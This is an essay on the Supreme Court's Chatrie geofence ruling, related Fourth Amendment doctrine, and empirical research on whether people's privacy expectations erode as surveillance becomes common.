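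Kagan also argued that Location History belongs more closely to the user than cell-site records do. Few people know that cell-site records exist, but many use their Location History like a journal, for instance to find the name of a restaurant. In *Chatrie*, this familiarity helped to show that the record was theirs. That reverses part of the reasoning in *Smith*, where telephone users' awareness that the company could record their calls counted against them.

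The government mainly argued that two hours is too short to matter. *Carpenter* had left open whether police could obtain less than seven days of records without a warrant, and the government asked for what Kagan called a "grace period" of some number of hours. She answered that a single trip can be private, and that police with a complete database can pick the most revealing two hours after the fact. She noted that agents in *Katz* had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. She also doubted that anyone could administer such a limit, asking whether an officer with a six-hour limit could request 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30.

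The government conceded that tracking someone into a private home would "probably" be a search even for two hours, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that officers cannot know in advance what the data will show. That is a strong objection, and exempting short periods of tracking would also have let police make many small requests that no judge reviewed.

### The justices who disagreed

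Justice Neil Gorsuch supplied the sixth vote but would have abandoned the expectations test. He wrote that nobody knows whether *Katz* depends on the privacy people do expect or the privacy they should expect, and he thought judges were badly placed to determine either. He preferred to ask whether the records were among Chatrie's "effects," the Fourth Amendment's old word for personal property. Chatrie could review, export and delete them, Google's terms called them "your" information, and Virginia law treats computer data as property.

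This approach should appeal to people worried about erosion, because a diary remains its owner's property no matter how many diaries the police have read. But it may make protection depend on how a company designs its service. Kerr, who had filed a brief supporting the government before the ruling, thought users probably lacked enough control over Location History, since Google generated the records and users could apparently delete entries but not rewrite them. Kerr's test is control rather than ownership, but a similar dispute could arise over property.

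In the main dissent, Alito argued that the Court should not have taken the case, because the evidence would almost certainly stand whatever the justices decided, and because Google had since moved Location History onto users' own devices. On the merits, he thought that Chatrie had chosen to give Google his location and so fell under the third-party doctrine. He added that the two hours of data were much less revealing than the records in *Carpenter*, and that the geofence centered on a public place. He asked why phone locations should get protection that bank records lack, when card payments can also show which clinics people visit and which churches they support.

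Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined most of Alito's argument on the merits but said she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter* or with the decision to hear the case. She thought that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in data he had voluntarily disclosed about his public movements. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of the dissent arguing that the Court should not have decided the case. Although the vote was six to three, only two justices signed an opinion saying that no search had occurred.

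### What the number of users shows

In *Chatrie*, the argument over the third-party doctrine came to depend on how many people use a service. The government accepted that carrying a phone may be unavoidable, but said that turning on Location History is not. Only about one-third of Google's account holders had turned it on, which suggested people could live without it. At oral argument, the government said the case would be "much closer" if 80 percent of active account holders had enabled it. The government also questioned whether even a phone is indispensable, since "something like 90 percent of people" have one.

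Suppose the same three figures were for ownership of thermal cameras. The second column below is an estimate, because no court has said how much use counts as "general" under *Kyllo*, but the direction is clear.

| Share of people using the technology | Police point the device at a home, under *Kyllo*'s clause | Police get users' location records from a company, on the government's argument | The same phone location records, under the majority's ruling |
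|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | Arguably not in general use, so a search | Users chose to share, so not a search | A search |
| 80 percent | Probably in general use, so perhaps not a search | A "much closer" case | A search |
| 90 percent | Almost certainly in general use, so perhaps not a search | Hard to avoid, so more likely a search | A search |

The figures have opposite effects because strangers could easily point a thermal camera at someone's home if many people owned one, whereas widespread phone ownership shows that people cannot easily avoid using a phone. Smartphones can record others and are also hard to do without, which is why phone cameras counted against Tuggle while dependence on phones helped Chatrie.

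Under the government's approach, early users of a service would have the least protection, because sharing data through a service few people use looks most like a free choice. Under *Kyllo*'s clause, people have the most protection while a device is new. A company or police force defending its monitoring would therefore have reason to argue that the service is little used in the first kind of case and that the device is common in the second.

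The majority refused to count users of Location History at all, partly because the one-third figure was weak evidence of choice. Google prompted people to turn the service on when they opened an account and again when they set up its apps, and it warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not say in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location, or that the government might obtain the data. The government's figure also appeared to include many millions of accounts in countries such as China, where collecting Location History is illegal.

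Kagan also objected that no percentage would work as a rule. She asked whether users would lose protection if a popular feature became less popular, and what would happen if nearly everyone in one age group used a feature but few other people did. It was unclear whether courts should count users of Google's service alone or of every similar service. Under such a rule, neither users nor police could know in advance which data the Constitution protected.

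The last objection was that the government had misunderstood how people use phones. Almost everything on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, including sending an email or saving a photo. A rule that protected people only if they carried a phone without using its apps would protect very little.

How common a technology is still matters under this reasoning. The opinion began by noting that more than nine in ten Americans own a smartphone, and it would have been harder to call phone use an ordinary part of life if only one in ten did. But the majority considered how many people own phones, not how many use a particular feature. Alito complained that police would now need a warrant for phone location data "regardless of how widespread a technology is." If that reading is right, a phone service could lose most of its users and those who remained would still be protected. It is less clear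 whether the same would be true for people who use an uncommon device other than a phone.

### Equilibrium adjustment

Kerr explains decisions like *Carpenter* with a theory called equilibrium adjustment, which holds that courts try to keep the balance between police power and privacy roughly where it was. Judges tighten the rules when a new technology greatly expands what police can do, and they may loosen them when it makes crimes easier to hide. On this account, *Carpenter* limited the third-party doctrine because applying it to phones would have given the government a surveillance power it had never had.

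The theory fits the overall direction from *Knotts* to *Chatrie*, and the *Chatrie* majority described its task in similar terms, quoting the founding-era baseline from *Kyllo*. But even the theory's author, Kerr, could not predict the outcome from it. He argued in the brief that Location History fell outside the theory because users had turned the service on voluntarily and because geofence warrants had not changed police power much. Surprisingly few prosecutions seemed to rely on the warrants, and Kerr's impression was that people who commit crimes generally had not enabled Location History. Richard Salgado, who had helped create Google's policy on the warrants, told Kerr that they were little more than "investigative lottery tickets" and that success stories were rare.

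Kagan acknowledged some uncertainty about how often the technique works, but looked at what the database could reveal about anyone in it. Both approaches measure how much power police have gained, either by the suspects they actually find or by what they could learn about everybody. The second kind of power can be harmful even if the technique rarely works, since the search for one robber exposed the movements of people who had nothing to do with the crime. Still, a theory that allows either measure explains decisions afterward better than it predicts them.

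Woodrow Hartzog, Evan Selinger and Johanna Gunawan, who have written about intrusions too small to trigger legal protection, reply that adjustment is impossible under present rules. Stated without qualification, that claim is hard to reconcile with *Jones*, *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. In all three, the government defended tracking with older precedents and lost. The majority in *Chatrie* also rejected the government's proposed exception for small intrusions, which would have supported the three writers' argument.

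A narrower version of the objection is convincing. The Court adjusted the rules for phones after what Roberts called "seismic shifts in digital technology," but police power can also grow in steps that are each unremarkable, as it did with pole cameras. For phone locations, the justices made an exception to the third-party doctrine but left it in place for the bank records that Alito mentioned. Courts can therefore adjust the rules, but that depends on judges noticing that a change is large.

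Protection also depends on the device. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* describes the Court as having "a particular romance with cell phones." In Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr called the opinion surprising and suggested that people may now have more constitutional privacy for what they do on their phones than for what they do at home. The results can be odd. Collecting two hours of phone location data was a search in *Chatrie*, but recording a man's front door for 18 months was not a search in *Tuggle*.

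### Alaska's alternative

Courts could also stop considering whether the public commonly owns the technology police use. In 2012 an informant told Alaska State Troopers that John McKelvey was growing marijuana on wooded land near Fairbanks, where trees hid the house and greenhouse from anyone on the ground. Two troopers flew past at about 600 feet, staying at least roughly a quarter of a mile away, and photographed the property through a lens with about 9x magnification. The troopers used the pictures, which showed plants in buckets inside the translucent greenhouse, to get a search warrant.

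In *State v. McKelvey* (2024), the state relied on the reasoning of *Ciraolo* and of *Kyllo*'s "general public use" clause, arguing that small planes are everywhere in Alaska and that anyone can buy a camera with a zoom lens. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected both points. Justice Borghesan wrote that passengers point their cameras at scenery and wildlife, and that there was no evidence they regularly inspect people's yards. The court also said that the lens's commercial availability was "not an appropriate measure" of whether the government had violated a reasonable expectation of privacy. If it were, protection would shrink as technology advanced.

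Borghesan quoted the Seventh Circuit's warning about circularity and added that people often adopt technologies before they understand them. Few who joined social media foresaw how much companies would learn from their data. A rule based on adoption treats these people as if they had agreed to consequences they did not know about.

Instead, Alaska's judges ask whether letting police use a method without constitutional limits would leave too little privacy and freedom for "a free and open society." If it would, using the method is a search. This is a normative question, close to the one Marshall wanted judges to ask in *Smith*. Under this test, cheaper equipment can strengthen the case for requiring a warrant. The court noted that drones could make aerial surveillance much more common, and treated that as a reason to require one.

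A drawback of this approach is that judges must decide how much privacy a free society needs. Gorsuch objects to federal judges doing this. Alaska's judges can answer that objection better than most, because their state constitution expressly protects privacy and the federal one does not. Their ruling is also fairly narrow. It applies when police use aircraft and magnifying equipment together to view the area around a home that people on the ground can't see. Two of the five justices would also have required a warrant for some observations with the naked eye. But the court left in place its earlier decisions allowing police on the ground to use binoculars.

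### Delay, good faith and data for sale

Protection for location records came late. Rehnquist promised in 1983 that there would be time enough to deal with dragnets, but five justices did not say until 2012 that tracking a car could violate a reasonable expectation of privacy. Geofence warrants were ten years old when the Court ruled on them. By then the original practice had largely ended, because Google could no longer answer requests for Location History. The ruling still matters for other companies. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice allows it to collect precise locations and sets no specific limit on how long it may keep them.

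The good-faith rule that would have denied Charles House any benefit from winning also covers officers who relied on a warrant that later proves invalid. The federal trial judge in *Chatrie* thought the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment, but admitted the evidence under this rule. The justices left open whether the rule applied, and NC Criminal Law expects the evidence to be admitted again on that basis. Lopez notes that Carpenter's conviction and 116-year sentence also stood despite his victory.

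The Supreme Court sent Chatrie's case back to the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to decide whether the warrant was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held that at least the warrant's later steps were invalid. The warrant did not say how officers should choose which users to investigate further. Officers first asked for more data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Judges had disagreed about geofence warrants before the ruling. In 2024, McKool Smith reported, the Fifth Circuit held that they were always unconstitutional, a month after a Fourth Circuit panel held that police did not need a warrant at all.

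Lopez predicts that lower courts will gradually narrow the protection, though this prediction does not describe cases decided since June 2026. Judges usually rule on whether a search was legal when a defendant asks them to exclude the evidence it produced, so they nearly always see searches that found evidence of a crime. They do not hear from the other people whose records police examined. Google was sometimes stricter than the judges who had signed the warrants. It objected to 3,000 warrants as too broad, and police did not pursue 2,500 of those.

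Lower courts also have to decide how far the ruling extends beyond phones. Kagan distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper in that case had tracked a car on public roads, whereas phones go into private places. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* points out that this distinction could work against people who challenge license plate readers, which record cars on the street. NACDL, the national association of criminal defense lawyers, advises its members to argue that the distinction shouldn't defeat such challenges, because a network of readers can reconstruct a person's movements much as phone records do.

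Police may be able to avoid the question by buying the data. Many apps pass location data to the advertising industry, and Criminal Legal News' *Beyond Geofence Warrants* reports that federal agencies buy it to run, in effect, geofence searches without a warrant. Like Chatrie, the people in that data did not choose to share their movements with the police, but here the company sells the records willingly instead of handing them over under a legal order.

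*Chatrie* does not clearly settle whether that difference matters. In one passage the majority says that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" location records, which would not obviously cover buying them. Elsewhere it says that police conduct a search when they "access" the records, which might include buying them. Senate Bill 4082, a bipartisan bill still pending in August 2026, would limit purchases of data that police would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

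## Whether people's expectations fall as monitoring becomes common

Courts can loosen the law by assuming that people expect less privacy as a device spreads. Whether people do is a factual question that lawyers answered mostly by intuition for decades. Justices Scalia, Stevens and Alito expressed concern about circularity, as did many scholars. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) makes a broader version of the claim, arguing that repeated exposure to doorbell cameras, smart watches and similar devices gets people used to being watched, and that they then become resigned to it.

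Someone who is "used to" being watched may have come to predict more monitoring or to mind it less. Only minding it less is a loss of the normative expectation. Many survey questions about privacy could refer to either change, so their exact wording matters.

### Before and after a Supreme Court ruling

Kugler and Strahilevitz reported the most direct test in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017). They surveyed 700 American adults about two weeks before the Supreme Court decided *Riley v. California*. On June 25, 2014, the Court held unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have just arrested. The researchers surveyed 751 people a week after the ruling, 1,399 after a year and 1,294 after two years. Each survey used a new sample, which a polling firm matched to the census on age, sex and race.

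Participants imagined police arresting a man for cocaine possession or attempted murder. They considered physical searches, such as opening his backpack or taking a blood sample, and phone searches, such as reading his text messages. For each search, they said whether the man would reasonably expect the police to do it and whether the Constitution let police do it without a warrant.

The first question is mostly about prediction and the second is about the law. Participants seem to have noticed the difference, because the crime they imagined affected their answers to the first question but not to the second. Neither question was about what police *should* be allowed to do, so the main results provide little evidence about whether participants approved.

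A week after the ruling, people expected slightly more privacy in their phones. The average rose from 2.79 to 3.00 on a five-point scale, and the share of phone searches that people thought required a warrant rose from 66% to 72%. A year later, both figures had returned to their starting levels, and they remained there the following year. Answers about physical searches did not change significantly at any point.

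The brief rise came entirely from the 40% of participants who said they had heard of the decision. Kugler and Strahilevitz suggest that these people deferred to a court they respected without thinking much about its reasoning. That would explain why the effect faded and did not spread to other kinds of search.

At the end of each survey after the ruling, the researchers told everyone what the Court had decided and repeated the phone questions. Among people who had not heard of the case, the average rose from 2.83 to 3.67, about four times the rise that the ruling itself had produced among the public. Kugler and Strahilevitz warn that participants may have been repeating what the survey had just told them. The researchers also told people about a ruling that let some employers refuse on religious grounds to cover contraception. This made them more willing to let employers refuse to cover flu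 shots, which the case did not concern. An experiment that gives people a fact and immediately asks for their opinion can therefore make attitudes look much easier to change than they are.

The study is strong evidence that a single court ruling does not reset what people expect, but weaker evidence about erosion, because *Riley* expanded privacy and the worry is about practices that reduce it. Kugler and Strahilevitz acknowledge that people might respond differently to a loss of privacy, though they think the best assumption is that the response would be similar. They also concede that expectations might shift over ten or twenty years, but argue that this would not stop courts from using surveys. Even if they are right about surveys in court, a norm that loosens over twenty years because people have grown used to a device has still eroded.

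### The answers that did fall

Kugler and Strahilevitz also asked whether several other police practices would violate people's reasonable expectations of privacy. They wanted to see whether *Riley* had affected views on other searches, but the answers also show whether expectations changed over two years. Higher scores again mean a stronger expectation of privacy.

| Police practice | June 2014 | July 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
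|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a car on public streets through its own GPS | 3.53 | 3.54 | 3.56 | 3.50 |
| Getting a robbery suspect's phone location from the phone company | not asked | 2.88 | 2.88 | 2.87 |
| Filming a public park where crime has occurred | 2.58 | 2.56 | 2.41 | 2.48 |
| Using face recognition on fans at the Super Bowl | 2.67 | 2.69 | 2.56 | 2.47 |
| Switching on a suspect's laptop webcam remotely | 4.03 | 4.02 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
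| Getting suspects' emails from an internet provider | not asked | 3.26 | 2.96 | 3.07 |

Views on location tracking hardly moved, although GPS and smartphones were already part of everyday life. The scores for webcams, face recognition and emails fell by small but statistically significant amounts. The drop for webcams, 0.28 points, was larger than the temporary rise after *Riley* and was still growing when the study ended. Kugler and Strahilevitz reasonably point out that *Riley* cannot have caused these falls, since they went in the opposite direction from the ruling and did not appear the week after it. But their description of popular expectations as "very stubborn" is less convincing for these three practices.

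Exposure isn't an obvious explanation for the falls either. Few people ever find out that police have switched on a webcam, so they are unlikely to have become used to it. They would have seen the camera in the park most often, and its score did not change significantly. The face recognition question mentioned "known terrorists," so worry about terrorism could have lowered that score without any change in how people felt about cameras. Wording matters in these surveys. Kugler and Strahilevitz found that calling the people searched "suspects," as several of these questions did, significantly lowered how much privacy participants thought reasonable.

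The researchers gave another reason to doubt that police practices change expectations: most people never see those practices. That is plausible for searches of bank records, but much less so for doorbell cameras, which people pass every day. They also noted that residents of heavily policed neighborhoods may adjust their expectations more than other people do. A national average could stay level while expectations fell among the people police watch most.

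### The same questions thirty years apart

Two years is a short time for a norm to erode, but two surveys allow a comparison across about 30 years. In a 1993 study, Christopher Slobogin and Joseph Schumacher asked people to rate the intrusiveness of various police methods from 0 to 100. In 2023, Jacobi and Jaeger repeated 15 of those questions with 118 American adults recruited through an online marketplace for paid tasks (*Katz's Imperfect Circle*, 2024). They chose methods on which the law had not materially changed since the first study.

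Of the 15 average ratings, 12 rose and two of the other three barely moved. They should have fallen if people grow to accept what police do routinely and courts allow.

| Police method | 1993 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading through bank records | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| Obtaining a person's voiceprint | 48.2 | 70.8 |
| Going through garbage in opaque bags | 45.0 | 57.7 |
| Following a pedestrian in a police car | 32.7 | 58.5 |
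| Watching someone in their yard with binoculars | 68.6 | 66.8 |
| Having a dog sniff a person's body | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Questioning someone on a sidewalk for ten minutes | 69.5 | 46.4 |

*Miller* left bank records without constitutional protection, but nearly half a century later people rated a search of them as almost as intrusive as a search of a bedroom, which scored 87.3. Since 1988, police have been free to go through garbage left outside a home, yet people objected to this more in 2023 than in 1993.

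These ratings also come closer to measuring a normative expectation than the answers about *Riley*, because someone can be certain that the government reads bank records and still call it extremely intrusive. In the only evidence that covers three decades, disapproval of familiar police methods has not faded.

The apparent rise is less certain. The two studies questioned different people, and 118 people is a small sample. Many of the 1993 participants were students, while the 2023 participants averaged about 42 years old, and the 1993 study found that younger people were less likely to rate police methods as intrusive. The older sample may therefore account for some of the increase, and could also hide a modest fall. The difference in samples is less likely to explain why the order of the ratings stayed similar. Methods that people found most intrusive in 1993 were generally still near the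 top in 2023, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.77.

The one large fall was for questioning on the sidewalk. Jacobi and Jaeger suggest that people may have become used to police stops, or that the Supreme Court's 1968 ruling in *Terry v. Ohio*, which allows brief stops on suspicion, influenced them. The ruling alone is a poor explanation, because it was already 25 years old when the first group gave its ratings. Years of news coverage of stop-and-frisk policing might have made ten minutes of questions seem mild. This fall is the best candidate for erosion in the data, but the two surveys don't show why it happened.

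Jacobi and Jaeger also asked about five methods that use newer technology. People rated a camera drone flying 400 yards above a backyard at 80.6. They rated an officer using smart glasses with face recognition to identify people at 60.9, lower than binoculars, though opinions on the glasses varied more than on any other method in the survey. On average, people rated the five newer methods as more intrusive than the fifteen older ones. This could mean that people object to novelty and will object less as they get used to the methods. It could equally reflect which methods the researchers picked, since one of the five was a hidden microphone on an office desk. Repeating the survey with the same scenarios in a few years would help show which explanation is right. It still would not show how people feel about a stranger wearing smart glasses, because the question was about a police officer.

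### Whether judges look at the evidence

If expectations are fairly stable, judges could use surveys to anchor the reasonable expectation of privacy test, but at present they rarely do. *The Role of Empirical Scholarship in Fourth Amendment Privacy Jurisprudence* (Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Eastwood, 2025) analyzed how lawyers used this kind of research in their briefs and how courts responded, and concluded that few courts had embraced it. An earlier study by Fradella of 338 federal decisions that mentioned social science found that 56.1% took a negative view of it. Judges were especially reluctant to rely on it for constitutional questions in criminal cases. Chief Justice Roberts called the statistics in a case about electoral districts "sociological gobbledygook" during oral argument in 2017.

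The surveys cited in *Chatrie* measured how many people own smartphones, not how many expect privacy. Jacobi and Jaeger found no significant correlation between their participants' ratings and the Supreme Court's holdings. In the version published in 2025, they write that court decisions do not commonly shape society's expectations, "nor do they reflect" them. They see a larger danger in judges mistaking their own expectations for society's.

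### Living under observation

The surveys measure whether attitudes changed, but not how they might change. The usual explanation is habituation, in which a reaction weakens with repeated exposure to its cause. A person with a new camera in the kitchen may think about it constantly in the first week and hardly at all by the third month.

In *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology described how its researchers equipped ten Finnish households with cameras, microphones and software that logged activity on computers, phones and televisions. The twelve participants filled in questionnaires every month, and the researchers interviewed them after six months and again after a year. All but one participant reported that the surveillance had caused annoyance, concern, anxiety or even anger.

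The researchers nevertheless concluded that people can gradually become accustomed to surveillance even if they oppose it. A person can stop reacting to a camera, and arrange the day around it, while still thinking it shouldn't be there. The study is therefore some evidence that exposure weakens people's reactions, but not that it leads them to approve of surveillance.

The study's design also limits what anyone can infer from it. The participants knew who was watching and why, and they had volunteered. People who most dislike surveillance would probably not volunteer for a year of it. No comparison group lived without cameras over the same period, so changes in mood could have had other causes. A tenant whose landlord installs a camera is in a different position from someone who agreed to help with research, and might take longer to get used to it or might never get used to it.

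Other residents' behavior has changed more clearly. In France, four pairs of students lived for a year at a time in an apartment with more than 70 sensors. They took steps to protect their data at first but eventually stopped. This looks like habituation, but it could also have been fatigue, since someone may tire of covering a camera every evening and still dislike the camera as much as before. Researchers can't tell which it was from behavior alone.

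### When common seems right

Expectations might also fall among people who are not monitored themselves, because people often infer that a behavior is acceptable from the fact that many others do it. Social psychologists call beliefs about what people do descriptive norms and beliefs about what people approve of injunctive norms. In 2015, Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas found that people automatically associated the ideas of "common" and "moral". Participants also inferred one kind of norm from the other and confused the two when recalling what they had read.

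Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, found that participants judged both selfish and generous acts more moral when they were common than when they were rare. Monitoring could therefore become more acceptable as it spreads, even if nobody argues for it. If most houses on a street have cameras, a new resident might conclude from that alone that filming the sidewalk is fine.

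In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) asked 2,671 participants across six studies for their views of various behaviors, told them that either 20% or 80% of people did these things, and asked again. Learning that a behavior was common made participants rate it as more moral and more widely approved. Learning that it was uncommon had a smaller, opposite effect. If that asymmetry holds for monitoring, news that a device is spreading would weaken the norm against it more than news of its decline would strengthen that norm.

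Participants also changed their views more when the behavior concerned fairness or convention than when it concerned harm or personal preference. Monitoring could fall into either group. Someone who sees a neighbor's camera as a question of etiquette may accept it once every house has one, but someone who has fled a violent partner may see the same camera as a danger however common cameras become. The effect is therefore likely to be weakest among people with the most to lose from being seen, although the experiments did not test this.

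None of these experiments was about surveillance. In Deutchman and colleagues' studies, participants read short descriptions online and reported their views moments after being given a percentage. As the end of the *Riley* surveys showed, people questioned this way may partly repeat what they have just read. The researchers did not check a year later whether the new opinions had lasted.

Larger surveys suggest that the association also exists outside the laboratory, but they don't show whether people accept behaviors because they are common or the reverse. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* analyzed how more than 35,000 people in 31 countries rated eight questionable behaviors, such as cheating on taxes. People who thought a behavior was more frequent tended to find it more justified. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across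 cultures* found a very strong correlation, 0.84, between how common and how appropriate people found 150 everyday behaviors. But people also do things more often because they are acceptable, which would produce the same correlation.

Approval of monitoring can also spread through persuasion. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) propose in *Global directions of change in moral norms* that moral norms change through arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. Two of these researchers also worked on the experiments about confusing what is common with what is moral, and the two accounts are compatible. The difference still matters for monitoring, because a norm that loosens through persuasion has not eroded. An approval rating alone does not show whether people were persuaded or simply got used to monitoring, so researchers would have to ask people why they approve and test whether they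 change their minds when the reason turns out to be false.

### Other people's disclosures and shifting comparisons

Each person who shares personal information online can make it easier for the next to do the same. In *The Impact of Relative Standards on the Propensity to Disclose* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2011), participants answered sensitive questions about themselves. They were more willing to admit to something when they learned that earlier participants had made sensitive admissions.

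But deciding to disclose something about oneself is different from accepting observation by others. The participants could choose what to reveal, unlike someone in the background of another person's video. The experiment isolates copying and cannot show that people who copy others would approve if a company or the police collected the same facts without asking.

The same researchers also varied the order of the questions. People disclosed more when the most intrusive questions came first, apparently because the later, milder ones seemed harmless by comparison. This complicates the common idea that privacy disappears through small steps. A company might get people to accept more monitoring by proposing something outrageous and then retreating to what it wanted. However, a questionnaire lasts minutes, and people may forget the starting point when the steps are years apart.

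Comparisons can also change what people count as a violation. David Levari and colleagues (2018) asked people to pick out blue dots from a series that ranged from purple to blue. As blue dots became rarer, participants began to call purplish dots blue. Similarly, when people screened proposals for scientific studies, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones as clearly unethical proposals became rarer.

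The worry about monitoring assumes that this process can work in reverse. If serious intrusions became more common, people might stop calling milder ones "intrusive", even those they would once have objected to. This could happen without anyone noticing, because each person would still sincerely oppose whatever they considered intrusive. The ratings from 1993 and 2023 do not fit this prediction well. Drones and phone tracking arrived between the two surveys, but people did not come to see voiceprints or searches of bank records as mild. The sidewalk stop is the only item that might fit.

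### Resignation

People who have stopped objecting to monitoring may still disapprove of it. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow (2019) use the term "digital resignation" for what people feel when they want to control what companies know about them but believe they can't. They argue that companies encourage this feeling, for example by writing privacy policies in jargon. Their argument about the causes of resignation is theoretical, and they don't measure whether resignation has grown as monitoring has spread.

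Resigned people expect little privacy (a low descriptive expectation) but still think they should have it (an intact normative one). They act like people who don't mind being monitored, since both click "accept" and leave the camera uncovered. *Privacy Nicks* treats resignation as a result of getting used to surveillance and argues that it biases what citizens and lawmakers regard as a fair tradeoff. Resignation would become erosion at that second step, which has the least direct evidence. People who feel powerless might lower their standards to match what they expect, or they might support a strict law as soon as someone proposes one.

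The *Riley* surveys show how much people's predictions about searches can differ from their beliefs about the law. Before the ruling, participants leaned slightly toward expecting police to search an arrested person's phone, yet they thought about two-thirds of the phone searches required a warrant. Researchers who had asked only the first question could have concluded that people did not expect much privacy. The two answers are consistent because police can get warrants, and the second concerns what the law is, not what it should be. To identify resignation, researchers would need to ask the same people repeatedly whether they think monitoring will happen and whether they think it should. AI assistants that read users' messages are too new for anyone to have done this over decades.

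Resignation may also depend on what people believe about one another. Deutchman and colleagues found that when participants learned how common a behavior was, their guesses about what other people consider moral changed more than their own moral judgments did. So as cameras spread, each person might still object privately but conclude that everyone else has stopped. *Behavioral contagion on social media* notes that people's impressions of what others do can also be far from accurate.

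Jacobi and Jaeger's second experiment suggests that such beliefs matter. They gave the same 118 participants eight scenarios in which police accessed information stored by a new technology. With each scenario, they said that some share of the public, from 23% to 89%, thought people had a reasonable expectation of privacy in that information. Participants expected more privacy when they read that a majority did, but the size of the majority, 51% or 89%, made no detectable difference. Some may just have been echoing the figure, as people did when Kugler and Strahilevitz told them about *Riley*. But if the effect is real, people who wrongly think they are alone in objecting could come to expect less privacy, and publishing what others actually think might raise their expectations again.

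## How small intrusions and the reuse of installed systems widen monitoring

Surveillance can grow even while people disapprove of it. A company or police force may add monitoring in steps too small for anyone to fight over, or the owner of an existing system may find new uses for it. The two often happen together, as when a doorbell camera bought to watch for parcels gains face recognition. The small-steps theory depends on people getting used to each step, whereas reuse can spread even if nobody's attitude changes.

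### Nicks and chops

In *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan define a privacy nick as a use of technology that makes personal information more widely known or used but carries little risk of immediate harm. They contrast this with a "chop", which creates a significant, immediate and unreasonable risk. Wearing glasses with a camera is a nick, because a stranger who notices the camera may bristle but few people would want the glasses banned. Stalking someone by running their photo through a face search site to identify them is a chop.

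The writers suggest four rough questions for telling nicks from chops. Their main example of a chop is Clearview AI, which gathered photos from across the internet and gave police a tool to identify people from their faces. They use Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera brand, as an example of a nick.

| Question | Clearview AI | Ring doorbells |
|---|---|---|
| How much cheaper does it make surveillance? | Much cheaper: one photo can identify a stranger | Much cheaper: street footage becomes quick and easy to get |
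| How far does it depart from existing norms? | Very far: hardly anyone knew such a database existed | Not far: people already knew security cameras |
| How much power does it give the watchers? | A great deal, to police | A great deal, through partnerships with police |
| How many people does it affect? | Over three billion images by January 2020 | More than 1.4 million doorbells sold in 2020 alone |

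Ring resembles a chop on three of the four questions, but the paper still treats it as a nick because it spread slowly and looked like something familiar. The paper adds that Ring would not have sold so well if it had alarmed people. That inference is weak because sales reflect the choices of buyers, not of the couriers and neighbors in the footage. Sales of thermal cameras are weak evidence of what residents expect for much the same reason.

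The example also shows a problem with the theory. If a nick is partly defined as an intrusion that people let pass, then it is true by definition that people let nicks pass. The theory makes predictions only if an observer can recognize a nick in advance from its cost, power and reach, and Ring was not small on those measures.

The same device can harm one person slightly and another severely. Most drivers lose little when a camera records their license plate, but a driver whom immigration officers are looking for may lose a great deal. If most people decide by majority vote whether to install the camera, they may approve a system whose worst effects fall on others.

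### Why the law lets small intrusions through

Hartzog and colleagues blame three tendencies in American privacy law, starting with its focus on harm. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court required people suing in federal court to show a "concrete harm" closely related to one American courts have traditionally recognized, even where Congress has expressly allowed the lawsuit. Someone filmed by twenty doorbell cameras on the way to work would struggle to identify a harm from any one of them.

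Lawmakers and judges also rely heavily on consent. Some writers argue that consent is meaningful only if requests are rare, the dangers are vivid and each decision matters enough to take seriously. Small intrusions fail all three conditions. Amazon's delivery drivers typically make at least 150 stops a day, according to a company statement quoted in SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026). If drivers had to give permission at every door with a camera, they would soon agree without reading anything.

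The third habit is to look at the immediate effects of one act on one person at a time. Judges ask whether police conducted a search by using a particular device on a particular day, and seldom consider the surveillance system a city has built up over ten years of purchases. The judges in *Carpenter* did consider a person's movements as a whole, but those in *Tuggle* declined to do the same for 18 months of video. Privacy law also tends to focus on what each person stands to lose, which gives people little reason to consider how their choices affect others.

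### Testing the slippery slope

Hartzog and colleagues accept that slippery slope arguments have a bad reputation. They present theirs as a forecast, which holds only if they can identify causes strong enough to keep the process going. It has five steps:

1. A small intrusion causes too little immediate harm for the law to stop it.
2. People get used to it.
3. The public, lawmakers and judges assess new monitoring by what people are used to, so each accepted intrusion becomes the baseline for the next.
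4. Measured from that baseline, the next intrusion also looks small.
5. Nobody intervenes before the total reaches a level that people would have refused at the start.

One of their examples is a checkout system that Amazon tried in some Whole Foods stores. Cameras and sensors recorded what shoppers picked up, and Amazon billed them after they left. Shoppers could sign in with a code instead of a palm scan, or avoid the system and pay at a kiosk. Amazon also said it did not plan to use the video for advertising. The writers think the system was still harmful because it would get shoppers used to being tracked. No safeguard inside the store could answer that objection, since it concerns what shoppers will later accept elsewhere. The argument therefore needs good evidence that the system would change what they accept.

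The evidence for the first step is strong, although *Chatrie* shows that judges sometimes protect people against brief intrusions. The second step is less certain because, although people stop reacting to cameras, the surveys covering 30 years found little sign that they had come to approve of familiar police methods. The third step describes part of the reasoning in *Tuggle* but doesn't hold for phone location records, where the Supreme Court used an older baseline. The fourth step is plausible wherever the third holds.

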